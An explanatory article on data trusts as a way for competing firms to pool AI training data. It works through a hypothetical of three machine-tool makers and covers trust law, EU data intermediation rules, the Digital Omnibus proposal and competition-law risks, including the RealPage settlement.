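# Data trusts for shared AI training data: how an independent steward governs data for several parties

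## What a data trust is and what problem it is meant to solve

In a data trust, an independent steward makes decisions about data on behalf of others, who can enforce the steward's duties to them. The idea goes back to legal writing of the early 2000s about protecting people's personal data. Since 2017, governments and researchers have also proposed data trusts to let several organisations pool data for training artificial intelligence (AI).

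In a hypothetical case, three competing manufacturers, A, B and C, run similar machine tools. Each wants a model that can predict breakdowns a few days ahead from vibration and temperature readings. Training the model requires records of past failures, which are scarce because well-maintained machines seldom fail. Each firm has about 400 such records, too few for a model its engineers would rely on. Together they have about 1,200, but none will share its records with the other two.

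### Why more records help

A model fitted to a few examples picks up coincidences. If the five spindles that broke in March all came off the same shift, the model may treat the shift as a cause. More examples make this mistake less likely. Pooling also gives the model more examples of rare faults. A fault behind one breakdown in a hundred appears about four times in A's records and about twelve times in the pool. B and C may also have run their machines in conditions that have never occurred in A's factory, such as a hotter hall or a harder alloy.

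The gain shrinks as the data grow. A common rough description is a power law:

error = floor + b × n^(−c)

Here n is the number of records, b sets the scale, and c sets how fast the error falls. The floor is the error that no amount of data removes, because some breakdowns give no warning. If c = ½, the rate at which the error of a simple average shrinks, and the avoidable error (the part above the floor) is 20 percentage points at 400 records, then pooling to 1,200 records divides it by √3, leaving about 11.5 points. Another tripling, to 3,600, leaves about 6.7. So the first 800 extra records remove 8.5 points and the next 2,400 remove only 4.9. For large neural networks c is usually smaller, so each tripling reduces the error by less. The arithmetic also assumes that B's records are as useful to A as A's own, which is true only if the machines and the firms' habits in logging failures are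 much alike.

When firms differ in size, the one that contributes the most data improves its model least. If A had brought 2,000 records and the others 400 each, the same formula would cut A's avoidable error by about 15 per cent and B's by about 62 per cent.

### Four reasons for refusing to share

The OECD's *Rethinking AI data*, a 2026 post about a study based on 25 interviews and two workshops, attributes much of the unused data on private servers to worries about legal risk and confidentiality. Confidentiality is a broad term, and in the manufacturers' case it helps to separate four reasons for withholding data.

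Maintenance logs raise privacy concerns for technicians because they name who did each repair and show who worked which night. Deleting the names may be enough to protect them, but in a team of three, the shift times alone can identify someone.

Sending out its logs exposes A itself to legal risk. It might breach data protection law or a contract with the company that supplied the machines. It could also weaken its claim to a trade secret. According to the OECD post, EU law protects a dataset as a trade secret if it is secret, valuable because it is secret, and safeguarded. The owner may show it to third parties only under strict safeguards. Competition law adds a further risk when the recipients are rivals.

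A can lose control of its records once B has them. B might promise to use them only for predicting breakdowns, then use them to estimate A's output or pass them to a machine vendor. A cannot recall a file that B has copied. The OECD post lists continuing control as an essential condition for sharing, and notes that each new use of personal data, copyrighted works or trade secrets often requires the holder's permission.

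A participant may fear that shared data, or a model trained on it, will strengthen its rivals more than itself. This competitive-advantage concern remains even if the records contain no names, the lawyers approve, and all three firms use the data exactly as they promised. B's production lines might stop less often, for example, which would lower its costs and let it win an order that A would otherwise have had.

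These reasons call for different remedies. Anonymisation helps with privacy, and legal advice and careful contracts reduce liability. Audits and computer systems that prevent users from copying the data help with control. None of these stops B from gaining, because B gains through the use that A permitted. A steward most clearly helps with loss of control, since it can refuse a new use or cut off a firm that breaks the terms. It is much less clear that a steward makes firms less afraid of helping their competitors, which may be the most important concern for A, B and C.

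### Steward, participants and data product

To set up a data trust, the three firms would appoint a steward, the independent person or body that runs it. This could be a non-profit company with its own board and staff that makes no machine parts and sells nothing to firms that do. The firms would authorise it to decide who may use the failure records, for what purpose and on what terms. According to an essay published by the Global Solutions Initiative, data trusts need not hold data themselves and may act as clearing houses for rights. The essay also warns that a data trust can be democratic, autocratic or plutocratic, so the firms would still have to agree on how the steward makes decisions.

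A, B and C are the participants, the organisations that contribute data, use the results, or both. DIAL's *Spotlight on data trusts* (2024) allows participants to be individuals, companies or public bodies. A machine-tool maker could later join to use the results without contributing data.

The trust produces a data product, which is data prepared for a defined use, with its documentation, quality checks and terms of access. The term is used in European work on "data spaces", shared frameworks for exchanging data between organisations. iSHARE's *Data Space Offerings*, a guide for people who build data spaces, describes a data product as a structured bundle of data, metadata and usage terms. The firms' raw logs would not qualify. A may record temperatures every second and B every minute, while C may file all spindle faults under a single code. The steward would have to reconcile the logs,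 check them, write down what each field means and attach conditions. For example, users may be allowed to use the data only to predict breakdowns, and forbidden to try to work out whose factory a record came from.

The finished product might be the cleaned dataset, a service that answers queries about it, or the trained model. Conditions on the model matter as much as those on the records. The OECD counts a model as data if it has memorised its training data, so a steward that gives one party the model may also be giving it some of another party's records.

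### Where the idea came from

In July 2018, Jack Hardinges of the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that promotes access to data, traced the idea of a data trust to a 2004 paper by the legal scholar Lilian Edwards. Edwards suggested that companies collecting personal data should owe the people concerned duties like those of a trustee, which would avoid some of the legal difficulty over what counts as consent. The paper dealt with individuals and the companies that collect their data, not with competitors pooling data.

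A review that the UK government had commissioned from the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti brought AI into the discussion in October 2017. The first of the UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) calls for a programme to develop data trusts, described as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements", between organisations that hold data and organisations that want to build AI with it. Hall and Pesenti stated that these were "not legal entities or institutions" but sets of relationships based on a repeatable framework. The aim, as Hardinges read it, was to spare the parties from negotiating every data-sharing agreement from scratch, but Hardinges still found the framework idea vague. The French arm of the consultancy Capgemini described a similar contract model that would give data holders a share of the intellectual property and profits, and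 permanent use of the technology.

In the same July 2018 survey, Hardinges counted five meanings of "data trust" in use. Besides the repeatable framework, people used the term for a mutual organisation owned by its members, a legal structure, a store of data with restricted access, and public oversight of companies' data use. Trūata, a venture of Mastercard and IBM, called itself a data trust although it kept each client's data separate.

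The ODI chose one meaning that October. The ODI's *Defining a data trust* calls it "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". Individuals or organisations that hold data (the trustors) hand some of their rights to control it to trustees, who decide who gets access and for what. The beneficiaries include those who get access and the people who benefit from what they make with it. The ODI added six requirements:

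- a clear purpose
- a legal structure with trustors, trustees and beneficiaries
- some rights and duties over the data
- a defined way of making decisions
- a description of how the participants share the benefits
- sustainable funding

It did not specify the technology. In 2020 Hardinges announced a change of wording to "independent, fiduciary stewardship of data". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with loyalty and care in another party's interest. The ODI had come to think that this duty was perhaps what distinguishes data trusts.

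By joining a data trust, A, B and C would give up some control over their data, much as people who set up an ordinary trust let trustees manage the property. Hardinges made this point about data trusts in the 2020 article, and therefore doubted that the term suits schemes such as BrightHive's, in which each member keeps control of its own data. Hardinges also expected many data trusts to add considerable friction to sharing, and thought that much of the job would be working out where that friction was worthwhile.

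In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence made a different proposal. They argued that individuals are in a weak position because they leave data behind all day and have neither the time nor the knowledge to bargain over it. They proposed that people pool their rights over their personal data, such as those under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in a legal trust. The people who set up the trust would also benefit from it, and independent trustees would exercise the rights for them and negotiate with companies. There would be many such trusts, and people could move between them. Some would be cautious, while others would share data generously for medical research. Delacroix and Lawrence thought frameworks like Hall and Pesenti's were useful, but could not see what those frameworks had in common with legal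 trusts, and discussed them under a heading about "trust" as a marketing tool.

| Definition | What a data trust is | Who puts data or rights in | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Pesenti, 2017 | A repeatable framework of agreements, with no legal entity | Organisations that hold data | The parties to each agreement |
| ODI, 2018 | A legal structure with independent trustees | Individuals or organisations that hold data | Those who get access, and people who benefit from the results |
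| Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019 | A legal trust over rights in personal data | Individuals | The same individuals |

These definitions conflict. An arrangement that is expressly not a legal entity or institution cannot also be a legal structure run by trustees, and a trustee who owes undivided loyalty to individuals cannot also serve the companies they are bargaining with. *Essential Requirements for Establishing and Operating Data Trusts* (Paprica, Sutherland and colleagues, 2020) notes that some later definitions directly contradict Hall and Pesenti's. The paper reports on a meeting of 19 people from 15 Canadian organisations and initiatives, most of them concerned with public-sector health data, and resolves the conflict by leaving legal form out of its working definition. Its minimum requirements still include a governing body that is accountable for its decisions and has more than one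 member, which is closer to the ODI's idea than to a set of template agreements.

The ODI's definition fits organisations pooling training data because it allows companies to be the contributors and provides someone to decide questions they did not foresee in their contracts, such as whether a fourth manufacturer may buy the model. The bottom-up version fits badly, because the GDPR gives people rights over data about themselves, and a vibration reading from a spindle is usually not about a person. A bottom-up trust in the example would more likely belong to the technicians, who could pool their rights over the log entries that name them and bargain with all three employers.

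In the ODI's version, trustees must act in the best interests of the beneficiaries. This would be difficult with A, B and C all as beneficiaries, because one firm's gain may be another's loss. According to the essay from the Global Solutions Initiative, the more broadly a trust defines its beneficiaries, the harder it is for trustees to justify what they do. Three beneficiaries may be enough to cause this problem if they are rivals.

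### Cooperatives, marketplaces and federated learning

Three other arrangements often come up alongside data trusts. One is the data cooperative, which *Terms of Care* (2026) describes as a democratic organisation in which individuals pool their data and decide together on governance, access and how to share the benefits. If the manufacturers formed one and decided by majority, B and C could outvote A on the use of A's records. The distinction between trusts and cooperatives is not always sharp, since Delacroix and Lawrence allow for trusts whose trustees must consult their members continuously.

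A data marketplace brings buyers and sellers together. The glossary in Deutsche Telekom's *Marketplace* describes it as an intermediary that offers catalogues and tools for ordering, billing and payment. Each seller decides what to sell and to whom, and no one decides for the sellers as a group.

In federated learning, each firm trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting updates to a coordinator, which combines them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes this as a way for firms to get a shared model without pooling the raw data. A steward can use the method, and it partly addresses the worries about privacy and control. But somebody must still decide who may use the finished model. If firm B may use it, B benefits from firm A's breakdown records even though those records never left A's factory.

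## The legal duties that bind the steward

A trust separates legal ownership of property from the right to benefit from it. In England and other common-law countries, whose private law grew largely out of court decisions, a person called the settlor transfers property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must use it for the beneficiaries. For example, a grandparent might put £100,000 in a solicitor's name for two grandchildren. The bank deals only with the solicitor, but the grandchildren can go to court if the solicitor misspends the money. They can also recover it from most people who receive it, though not from someone who gave something of value in exchange without knowing about the trust.

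A trust requires a settlor who intends to create it, identifiable property and identifiable beneficiaries. A, B and C could sign a deed that makes each of them a settlor and a beneficiary, with the steward as trustee. The difficulty would be the property, which here is 1,200 breakdown records.

### Can data be trust property?

English courts have been reluctant to treat information as property. Someone who sends a file still has it, unlike someone who gives away a car. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a firm that managed a publisher's subscriber database refused to hand it back until the publisher paid its bill. A garage may keep a car until the owner pays, but the Court of Appeal ruled that the firm could not keep the database, because nobody can possess a database in the way that a garage possesses a car.

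The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirmed that a digital thing can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a right that a court can enforce, the two traditional categories. Parliament left the courts to decide which digital things qualify. The Law Commission, the official body that proposed the reform, had in mind assets such as crypto-tokens, which only one person at a time can spend, and did not think ordinary data files qualified.

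A settlor can still put rights over data into a trust, because the law already treats many rights as property. A could license the steward by contract to use A's 400 records to predict breakdowns, and the steward would hold the benefit of that contract on trust. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) applies this approach to individuals, who would delegate their data rights, or the beneficial interest in them, to trustees. Wendy Hall, who chaired the group of legal, technical and policy experts behind the report, wrote in the foreword that "data trust" now has a literal meaning in trust law as well as the figurative one that Hall and Pesenti gave it in 2017.

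It is less clear which rights the manufacturers have to give. UK and EU law give the maker of a database a property right if it has invested substantially in collecting or checking the contents. But the EU's Data Act removes that right for data generated by connected devices, and the vibration readings would probably come from such devices. In the EU, A's licence might therefore amount to little more than a promise not to sue the steward for misusing a trade secret. It is also unclear whether the technicians can transfer their GDPR rights to a trustee or only authorise someone to exercise them.

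Whether the trust holds the data itself or only rights over it matters most when an outsider obtains a copy without permission. Suppose the steward sells a copy to a machine vendor. If the records were trust property, A might be able to claim the copy from the vendor. If the trust holds only a licence, A can still sue the steward, but to sue the vendor it must rely on the law of confidence and trade secrets and show that the vendor knew or should have known that the data was confidential. The choice has much less effect on the steward's own duties, because a steward that holds a licence on trust owes a trustee's duties whenever it uses the licence.

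### Loyalty, care and impartiality

Under the duty of loyalty, a trustee may not profit from its position or act where its own interests conflict with those of the beneficiaries, unless the beneficiaries or the deed permit it. Courts apply this strictly. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor advising a family trust learned a good deal about a company in which the trust held shares. The solicitor and one of the beneficiaries bought more of the shares for themselves, turned the company round and made a large profit. Although the trust also profited and nobody had acted dishonestly, the House of Lords ordered the two to hand over their gains, less an allowance for their work. Two of the judges were willing to call the information trust property, but Lord Cohen, who agreed on the result, did not think information was property in the strict sense.

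This rule is useful for data because misuse often causes losses that nobody can prove. If the steward used the pooled records to start a maintenance consultancy, A could demand that the steward give up the consultancy's profits without having to show that A had lost any customers.

Under the Trustee Act 2000, which applies in England and Wales, the duty of care requires a trustee to use the care and skill that are reasonable in the circumstances. The standard is higher for a trustee that has or claims special expertise, such as a steward that advertises its skill in data security. But deeds often limit liability for breaching this duty. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that excused trustees from liability for everything except actual fraud. A badly drafted deed could therefore leave A with much less protection than it expects from a trustee.

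Impartiality is the steward's duty not to favour one participant over another. It differs from neutrality, which means that the steward has no interest of its own in how the data is used. A neutral steward could still favour one participant, perhaps because that participant's engineers are easier to deal with.

### When a use helps one participant and hurts another

Suppose a fourth manufacturer, D, offers €300,000 for a licence to the finished model, and the deed splits fees equally among A, B and C. But D sells mainly in A's region, and A expects to lose €250,000 in profit once D's machines break down less often. If the steward accepts, B and C each gain €100,000, A loses a net €150,000, and the three together gain €50,000.

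If the steward owed undivided loyalty to each firm separately, it could not act. Giving D a license would hurt A, and refusing would cost B and C their fees. An agent who takes on two clients with conflicting interests has the same problem and normally needs the informed consent of both. A trustee's position is easier because it owes its duties to all the beneficiaries under one deed, which sets out the purposes of its powers.

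*Edge v Pensions Ombudsman* (1999) illustrates what impartiality requires. The trustees of a pension scheme had used a surplus to help working members and their employers, and given nothing to retired members. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, holding that trustees may prefer some beneficiaries to others if they use their power for its proper purpose, consider what is relevant and disregard what is not.

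On this approach the steward serves the purpose written into the deed. If the purpose is to reduce breakdowns across the industry, the steward may license the data to D after honestly considering A's loss. If the purpose is to improve maintenance at the three founding firms, selling to D may be outside the steward's powers. In either case, A can insist on a fair decision made for the right purpose, but not that its own interest come first. This may be less than a firm expects when told that the steward owes it loyalty.

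The firms could settle some conflicts in advance. If every new use required unanimous consent, A could block D, but any firm could also block a use that barely affected it. The firms could instead agree that the steward would pay A €250,000 in compensation from D's fee and split the remaining €50,000 among them, leaving each about €16,700 better off. But only A knows what it expects to lose, and it would have a reason to exaggerate. A rule that keeps D out to protect A could also breach competition law.

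Secrecy between the participants needs its own clause. In *Kelly v Cooper*, which the Privy Council in London decided on appeal from Bermuda in 1992, an estate agent acted for the owners of two neighbouring houses. The agent did not tell one owner that the buyer had already agreed to buy the house next door, a fact that might have raised the price. The court found no breach of duty. It reasoned that sellers know estate agents act for their competitors, so the contract could not have required the agent to pass on another client's confidential information.

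A steward that serves rival firms needs similar protection. Trustees must normally account to beneficiaries for how they run the trust, so A could learn B's breakdown rate from the trust's records. But if the deed closes those records to A, the firm can no longer check for itself whether the steward treated it fairly. An independent auditor could check this for all three firms.

These duties could make A less worried about a steward that is careless, self-interested or biased, but they do little about the competitive-advantage concern.

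### Trust, contract, company, foundation or association

The Ada Lovelace Institute's working group thought contracts and companies were more suitable than trusts for organisations that want to share data with each other. An independent steward can operate within either a contract or a company. The group noted that contracts and companies are already used for this purpose, while data trusts still needed testing.

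In *Fostering trustworthy data sharing*, Stalla-Bourdillon, Carmichael and Wintour object to the English trust mainly because it is not a legal entity, so it cannot itself sign contracts or take over any liability from the firms that supply and use the data. They prefer a foundation under the laws of Jersey or Guernsey, which is a legal person with its own charter. A council, which can include participants, makes the decisions. A guardian, independent of the council, checks that the foundation keeps to its purpose, and the charter or rules can let the guardian veto the council's decisions. Some trusts have a comparable figure called a protector, but the paper cites a lawyer, Le Cornu, for the view that the guardian's powers go further. The paper treats the guardian as the independent data steward, so the steward supervises decisions that others make.

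The foundation has a serious gap for A because, under Jersey's foundations law, neither the foundation nor the people who run it owe the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty. A would have to rely on the guardian, or write its own rights into a separate contract. Without such a contract, a Jersey foundation might not meet the ODI's 2020 description of a data trust as fiduciary stewardship.

For England, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues suggest a company limited by guarantee, a form common among British non-profits, which has members but no shareholders. Its articles could create a guardian, but English law has no equivalent statutory office, and the proposal leaves open whether a guardian who exists only in the articles would be strong enough. Members can normally change a company's articles by a three-quarters vote. With three equal members, all three must agree. If D joined as a fourth, any three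 could abolish the guardian over the other's objection, unless the founders had entrenched the role.

A company, foundation or association is itself the steward, so the table below shows who can hold its directors, council or board to account. Participants can also sign a contract with the steward and sue it for breach.

| Legal form | Who can sue | Who can remove | What happens on insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|
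| English trust | Any beneficiary | Whoever the deed names, or a court | The trustee's personal creditors cannot take trust property, and a new trustee can take over |
| Contract | The parties, and any outsider to whom the contract gives rights | The parties, on the terms they agreed | Creditors can claim the steward's assets, so participants need clauses on returning and deleting data |
| English company limited by guarantee | Mainly the company; a member needs a court's permission to sue on its behalf | The members, by simple majority | The company's assets go to its creditors, and members owe only the sum they guaranteed |
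| Jersey foundation | The guardian and others with standing can apply to the Royal Court | Whoever the foundation's rules name, with the court as a last resort | The foundation's assets go to its creditors |
| German registered association | Mainly the association | The members' assembly | The association's assets go to its creditors, and members are not normally liable |

The trust's advantage is clearest in insolvency. A consultancy acting as steward might collapse owing €2 million in office rent. The landlord has no claim on the firms' licences if the consultancy holds them on trust, but if it holds them in its own right, the liquidator may try to sell any that are transferable, perhaps to a machine vendor. A clause ending A's licence if the steward becomes insolvent would help, although since 2020 UK law has prevented many suppliers from ending a contract simply because the customer is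 insolvent. The firms can also combine the forms by setting up a company to act as trustee.

German law does not offer founders the common-law trust. It limits ownership of things to physical objects, and a data trustee in Germany usually works under a contract. From 2024 to 2025, researchers in Darmstadt and Marburg studied which legal forms would suit data trustees. According to ZEVEDI's *Schlussbericht Fördervorhaben ReFo_DaT*, the 2026 final report from the Darmstadt half of the project, they held 26 interviews covering 28 data trustee projects, 22 of them funded under federal programmes for data trustees. They then drew up 28 questions that founders should ask and answered them for nine legal forms, including partnerships, limited companies, cooperatives, associations and foundations. The team used the answers to build an online tool that suggests a form based on the founders' priorities,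 and drafted model articles with a law firm's help.

Several of the questions concern control, including how independent the management should be, how closely members should supervise it, whether some members may have more rights than others, and whether an outside investor may join. Legal forms differ widely on these points. In a GmbH, the ordinary German limited company, the shareholders can give the managing director binding instructions and can normally dismiss the director at any time. If A, B and C owned the GmbH, a majority of them could therefore end its independence.

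In an AG, or stock corporation, the management board runs the company on its own responsibility, and the supervisory board can dismiss it only for good cause. A foundation has no members who could outvote one another, but its founders may struggle to correct a badly chosen purpose. A form that limits the owners' power over the management seems to suit rivals better, even if it costs more to set up. ZEVEDI mostly interviewed funded projects, many of them still under development, so its interviews are better evidence of what founders want than of how these forms work in a dispute.

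### Neutrality rules in the Data Governance Act

EU law can impose further duties on the steward, whatever its legal form. The 2022 Data Governance Act regulates data intermediation services, which connect people or companies that hold data with those who want to use it. Providers must notify a national authority before they start. They may use the data only to make it available to users, and they must run the service through a legal entity separate from their other businesses.

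The Act also forbids providers to vary the price according to whether a client buys their other services. Providers may use records of who exchanged what with whom, but only to develop the service. If a client asks, they may store, clean, convert or anonymise data to make the exchange easier. They must give clients fair and non-discriminatory access. If they store data, they must also have a way for clients to retrieve it if the provider becomes insolvent.

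Most of these rules are about neutrality, though the one on fair access also requires some impartiality. Under the Act, an intermediary must act in the client's best interest only when the client is an individual, so A, B and C would have no fiduciary claim against an intermediary.

The Act might not apply to the firms' arrangement. It covers services open to an undetermined number of participants and excludes those that only a closed group uses. It also excludes a service that transforms data to add substantial value and licenses the result without establishing a commercial relationship between the data holder and the user. A steward that trains a model on the firms' records and licenses only the model could fall under this second exclusion.

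### The Digital Omnibus proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal the Act and move a shorter set of rules into the Data Act, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make the regime for intermediaries voluntary, so providers could operate without registering. Those that met the conditions could join a public EU register and use an official label and logo. A provider that broke the rules and did not fix the problem after a warning would lose both the label and its place on the register.

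A registered provider still could not use the data for its own ends, but it would no longer need a separate legal entity. It could sell further services, such as analysis, through a "functionally separate entity" if the client explicitly asked for them. The provider could use the data only for the service requested, and could not base its intermediation prices on whether the client bought that service. Gatekeepers, the very large platforms designated under the EU's Digital Markets Act, could not sell such services.

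Micro and small enterprises would be exempt from these conditions on further services. A small enterprise in the EU has fewer than 50 staff, so the exemption would probably cover many data trusts. The European Commission's list of registration conditions also omits the current duties on fair access and on retrieving data after an insolvency.

The proposal would be clearer about closed groups. A service could not register if a closed group were its only user and only that group could admit new members. A, B and C's steward might therefore qualify if it decided whether D could join, but not if the three firms made that decision.

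None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). A compromise text from June had kept both the voluntary regime and functional separation (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

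The Council and the European Parliament can begin talks only when the Parliament has its own position. It had none on 25 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), and Rudl reported that it was due to agree one in February. In June, the Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft with new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). A draft opinion for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) aims to preserve intermediaries' neutrality with stronger safeguards on transparency, security, accountability and secondary uses of data. The 2022 rules stay in force until the two institutions agree.

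### The dispute over strict neutrality

Supporters of strict neutrality worry about what an intermediary can learn. A steward that also sold maintenance software could use A's records to improve its product, or infer from B's queries that B was about to install a new type of machine. Neither firm would be likely to notice. If the rules require the steward to be a separate company, the firms can check that from outside. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, wants lawmakers to reject the new chapters unless they restore or improve the existing safeguards.

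Critics reply that an intermediary has no good reason to exist as a business if it has no right to exploit the data and can sell little alongside the exchange. Citing an evaluation of the Act, the European Commission argues that the rules are too strict for providers to sustain themselves financially, and that compulsory regulation has imposed unnecessary costs on a young market. A voluntary label would still let neutral providers distinguish themselves.

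Intermediaries' weak revenues may be due to low demand for data sharing rather than to neutrality, and selling analysis on the side would not make more firms want to share. The incentive argument also applies mainly to outside investors. A, B and C want the model, so they have a reason to pay for a steward that makes no profit. However, a steward that depended on fees from its largest participant might be tempted to favour that participant.

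Legal separation protects participants less than it may seem to, because one parent company can own both the intermediary and the software business. It helps most if the software business becomes insolvent, since the intermediary can survive.

For competitors, the most valuable rule is probably the ban on the intermediary using the data for its own purposes, because it would assure A, B and C that their steward will not become another competitor. The current Act contains this ban. The Commission's proposal keeps it, but only for providers that choose to register.

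## When pooling competitors' data breaks competition law

A steward with no business of its own can still break competition law if it helps the participants stop competing with each other. Suppose firms A and B are bidding for the same order. A does not know whether B has idle machines and might quote low, so it keeps its own quote down. If the steward's reports show that B's machines are booked for six months, A can safely ask for more. The customer then pays more, even though the two firms have never spoken.

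Firms worry that rivals will undercut or overtake them, and competition law exists to keep that pressure on them. A data-sharing rule that froze the firms' market shares would remove that worry, but a competition authority might well treat it as a cartel.

### Hub-and-spoke exchange

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", in which firms coordinate without reaching an agreement. According to the European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note to the OECD, exchanging information can by itself breach Article 101 if it can reduce uncertainty about how competitors will behave. Courts presume that a firm that receives a rival's sensitive information and stays in the market takes that information into account. To rebut this presumption, the firm must publicly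 distance itself from the exchange or report it.

In a hub-and-spoke exchange, competitors (the spokes) pass sensitive information to each other through a third party (the hub). In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission lists suppliers, retailers and online platforms as examples of hubs and warns that a shared pricing algorithm can have the same effect. A data steward that governs competitors' data is in a similar position to these hubs.

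A firm that shares sensitive information with a steward would be liable if it agreed, even tacitly, that the steward could pass the information to a competitor, or if it could have foreseen this and accepted the risk. It would not be liable for a leak that it could not reasonably have foreseen. The steward would be liable if it meant to further the firms' anti-competitive aims and knew, or could have foreseen, what they were doing. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, for organising meetings for two cartels in plastic additives and supplying them with sales data, even though it did not trade in the additives itself.

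### What makes an exchange risky or safe

Information about future prices or quantities is the riskiest to exchange. The Commission also treats costs, capacity, customers and plans to enter or leave a market as potentially sensitive. Technical information is usually safer. The Commission's examples include safety matters and whether particular equipment is suitable, but not a company's plans to adopt it.

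Data that identifies a company is riskier than aggregated data because it can help members of a cartel see who has departed from their agreement. Aggregation may not prevent this in a market with very few firms, since they can infer from a fall in the average price that someone has cut prices. In the Commission's example, three firms with 80 per cent of a stable market exchange their costs to compare efficiency, and even aggregated figures could help them collude.

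Older data is safer to share. In past cases the Commission has treated company-specific data more than a year old as historical, but there is no fixed limit. The Commission suggests that data may count as historical if its age is several times the average length of contracts in the industry. In a 2019 case involving Sony, however, an EU court found that the results of past auctions were still highly relevant to competitors. Frequent exchanges are generally riskier than occasional ones, and raw data can be less sensitive than processed data, especially if each firm processes it with its own method. A steward that cleans and standardises the firms' data may therefore make it more sensitive.

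Some exchanges are unlawful "by object", which means that an authority need not prove any effect on the market. Exchanges of current prices, production capacity and sales forecasts have all fallen into this group. A data pool generally does not, provided the firms can show that it has real and sufficiently large benefits for competition. One benefit the Commission recognises is training algorithms on broader data. If a pool does restrict competition, the firms can still defend it by proving that:

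- it makes them more efficient
- consumers get enough of the gain to outweigh the harm
- no less restrictive method would work
- substantial competition remains

A pool can also harm competitors left out of it. The Commission sees this risk when the data is strategically important, the members cover much of the market and outsiders cannot get access. Members of Insurance Ireland, a trade association, shared a database of claims to detect fraud, and the participants made up 98 per cent of the market. In 2022 the Commission accepted the association's promises of fairer access.

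If A, B and C dominate their market, competition law may push the steward to admit D, the fourth manufacturer, even if A objects. The steward could charge D a fee and require it to contribute data, as long as the terms are fair and non-discriminatory.

### The end of the American safe harbour

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge information exchanges under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

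For many years firms also had a safe harbour. In a 1996 policy on health care, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they would not normally challenge surveys of prices and wages that met certain conditions. A third party had to run the survey, using data more than three months old. Each published figure had to draw on at least five providers, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it, and the results could not let readers identify any provider's prices or pay. Firms in other industries came to rely on the same conditions.

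The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, calling it too permissive on information sharing, and the FTC followed in July. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. The law firm Pillsbury notes that those guidelines had included "antitrust safety zones".

The agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance in February 2026. The FTC asked, among other things, whether the guidance needed to cover algorithmic pricing and data sharing. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were still working on the guidance in July. The American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* urges them to address both topics without being so prescriptive that they discourage useful collaboration.

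A, B and C would not have met the old conditions anyway, because there are only three of them and each supplies a third of the data. Pillsbury also notes the agencies' view that properly structured exchanges of technical information about cyber threats are unlikely to be a problem. This may reassure the three companies more, because a record of how a spindle failed is closer to that kind of information than to a price survey.

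### RealPage: training a pricing model on rivals' data

RealPage is the largest US provider of software for setting rents in ordinary apartment buildings. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025.

According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage collected landlords' non-public rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from their property management software. It trained models on this data to predict how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a unit, or an existing tenant to renew. At "runtime", when its pricing software produced a price for a particular building, it used those predictions along with competitors' data.

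The government alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and use the software to align their pricing. It also accused RealPage of monopolising, or trying to monopolise, the market for such software, arguing that other suppliers could not compete without similar access to landlords' data. Some features allegedly favoured higher rents. For example, the software would not recommend a price below a floor based on competitors' data, but could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at meetings for RealPage's users.

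According to ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation preceded the lawsuits, prosecutors said one landlord had told RealPage that it raised rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software. This figure does not show how much of the increase RealPage caused, because there is no comparison with similar buildings that did not use the software. A lawyer for RealPage said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Newsday reported that landlords were free to reject the software's recommendations.

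RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025, without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. Under the settlement, it generally cannot use competing landlords' non-public data at runtime. The settlement makes a narrow exception for buildings with too little history of their own, for which RealPage may use data from a different metropolitan area, and another for some old market surveys.

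RealPage can still train models on rivals' non-public data, but only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force. Lease data that is 16 months old automatically meets the second condition, because few leases last much longer than a year. RealPage cannot use rivals' rents, even when they are old enough, except in a model that predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. Existing models may distinguish between states but not smaller areas, and new models trained on such data may not distinguish between any areas within the country. RealPage must retrain any model that breaks these rules. A monitor will check its compliance for at least three years.

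The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes stricter terms for Willow Bridge, one of the property managers, which runs more than 240,000 apartments. Willow Bridge may not use outside pricing software trained on other landlords' data, or combine data from the owners it works for.

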